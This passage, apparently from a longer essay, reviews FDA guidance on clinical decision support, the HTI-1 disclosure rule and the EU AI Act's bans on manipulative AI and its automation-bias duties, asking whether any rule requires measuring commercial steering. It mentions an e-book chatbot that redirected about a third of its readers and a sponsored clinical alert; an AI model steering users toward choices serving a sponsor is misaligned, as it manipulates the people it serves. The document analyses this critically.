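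The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from January 29, 2026, and is nonbinding. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced stricter guidance from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 guidance thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision stopped treating automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software, as a factor in deciding whether software merely supports a professional's decision. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the guidance still warns about automation bias and still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. But whether software is excluded from device regulation depends on its purpose and what clinicians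 can review, not on how often they follow wrong advice.

A separate 2024 federal rule, known as HTI-1, requires certified health-record software to let clinicians see a decision-support prompt's sources, developer and funder. For prompts that follow published evidence, the software must also let designated users export clinicians' feedback, including the action taken. This export comes close to a basic log, but the rule doesn't require anyone to analyse the data. HTI-1 also introduced more detailed disclosures about predictive AI, but the health department proposed removing them in December 2025.

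A doctor who reads a disclosed sponsor's name learns of a commercial interest, but not whether it changed the advice. Docnotes' *When Sponsored CDS Is a Crime* (2020) shows a sponsored Practice Fusion alert about Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, that complied with the transparency rule of its time.

The EU AI Act addresses steering more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a choice they would not otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm. A randomised promotion test can provide evidence that they would have chosen differently. The e-book chatbot redirected about a third of its readers, but few courts would consider an unwanted novel significant harm, and the case would be much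 stronger if a system had led someone to have an unnecessary operation.

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a system's output. Those people could include a clinician who uses a diagnostic tool, but probably not a patient alone with a chatbot. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and their makers to monitor performance after launch. These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The duties won't apply to most shopping assistants, because most are not high-risk systems.

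None of these American or European rules specifically requires a company to run a holdout group, break down acceptance rates by revenue or test whether users catch wrong advice. The EU's monitoring duty could eventually lead to some of these measurements for medical AI, depending on how regulators interpret it. Until then, a hospital that wants them has to ask for them in its contract.
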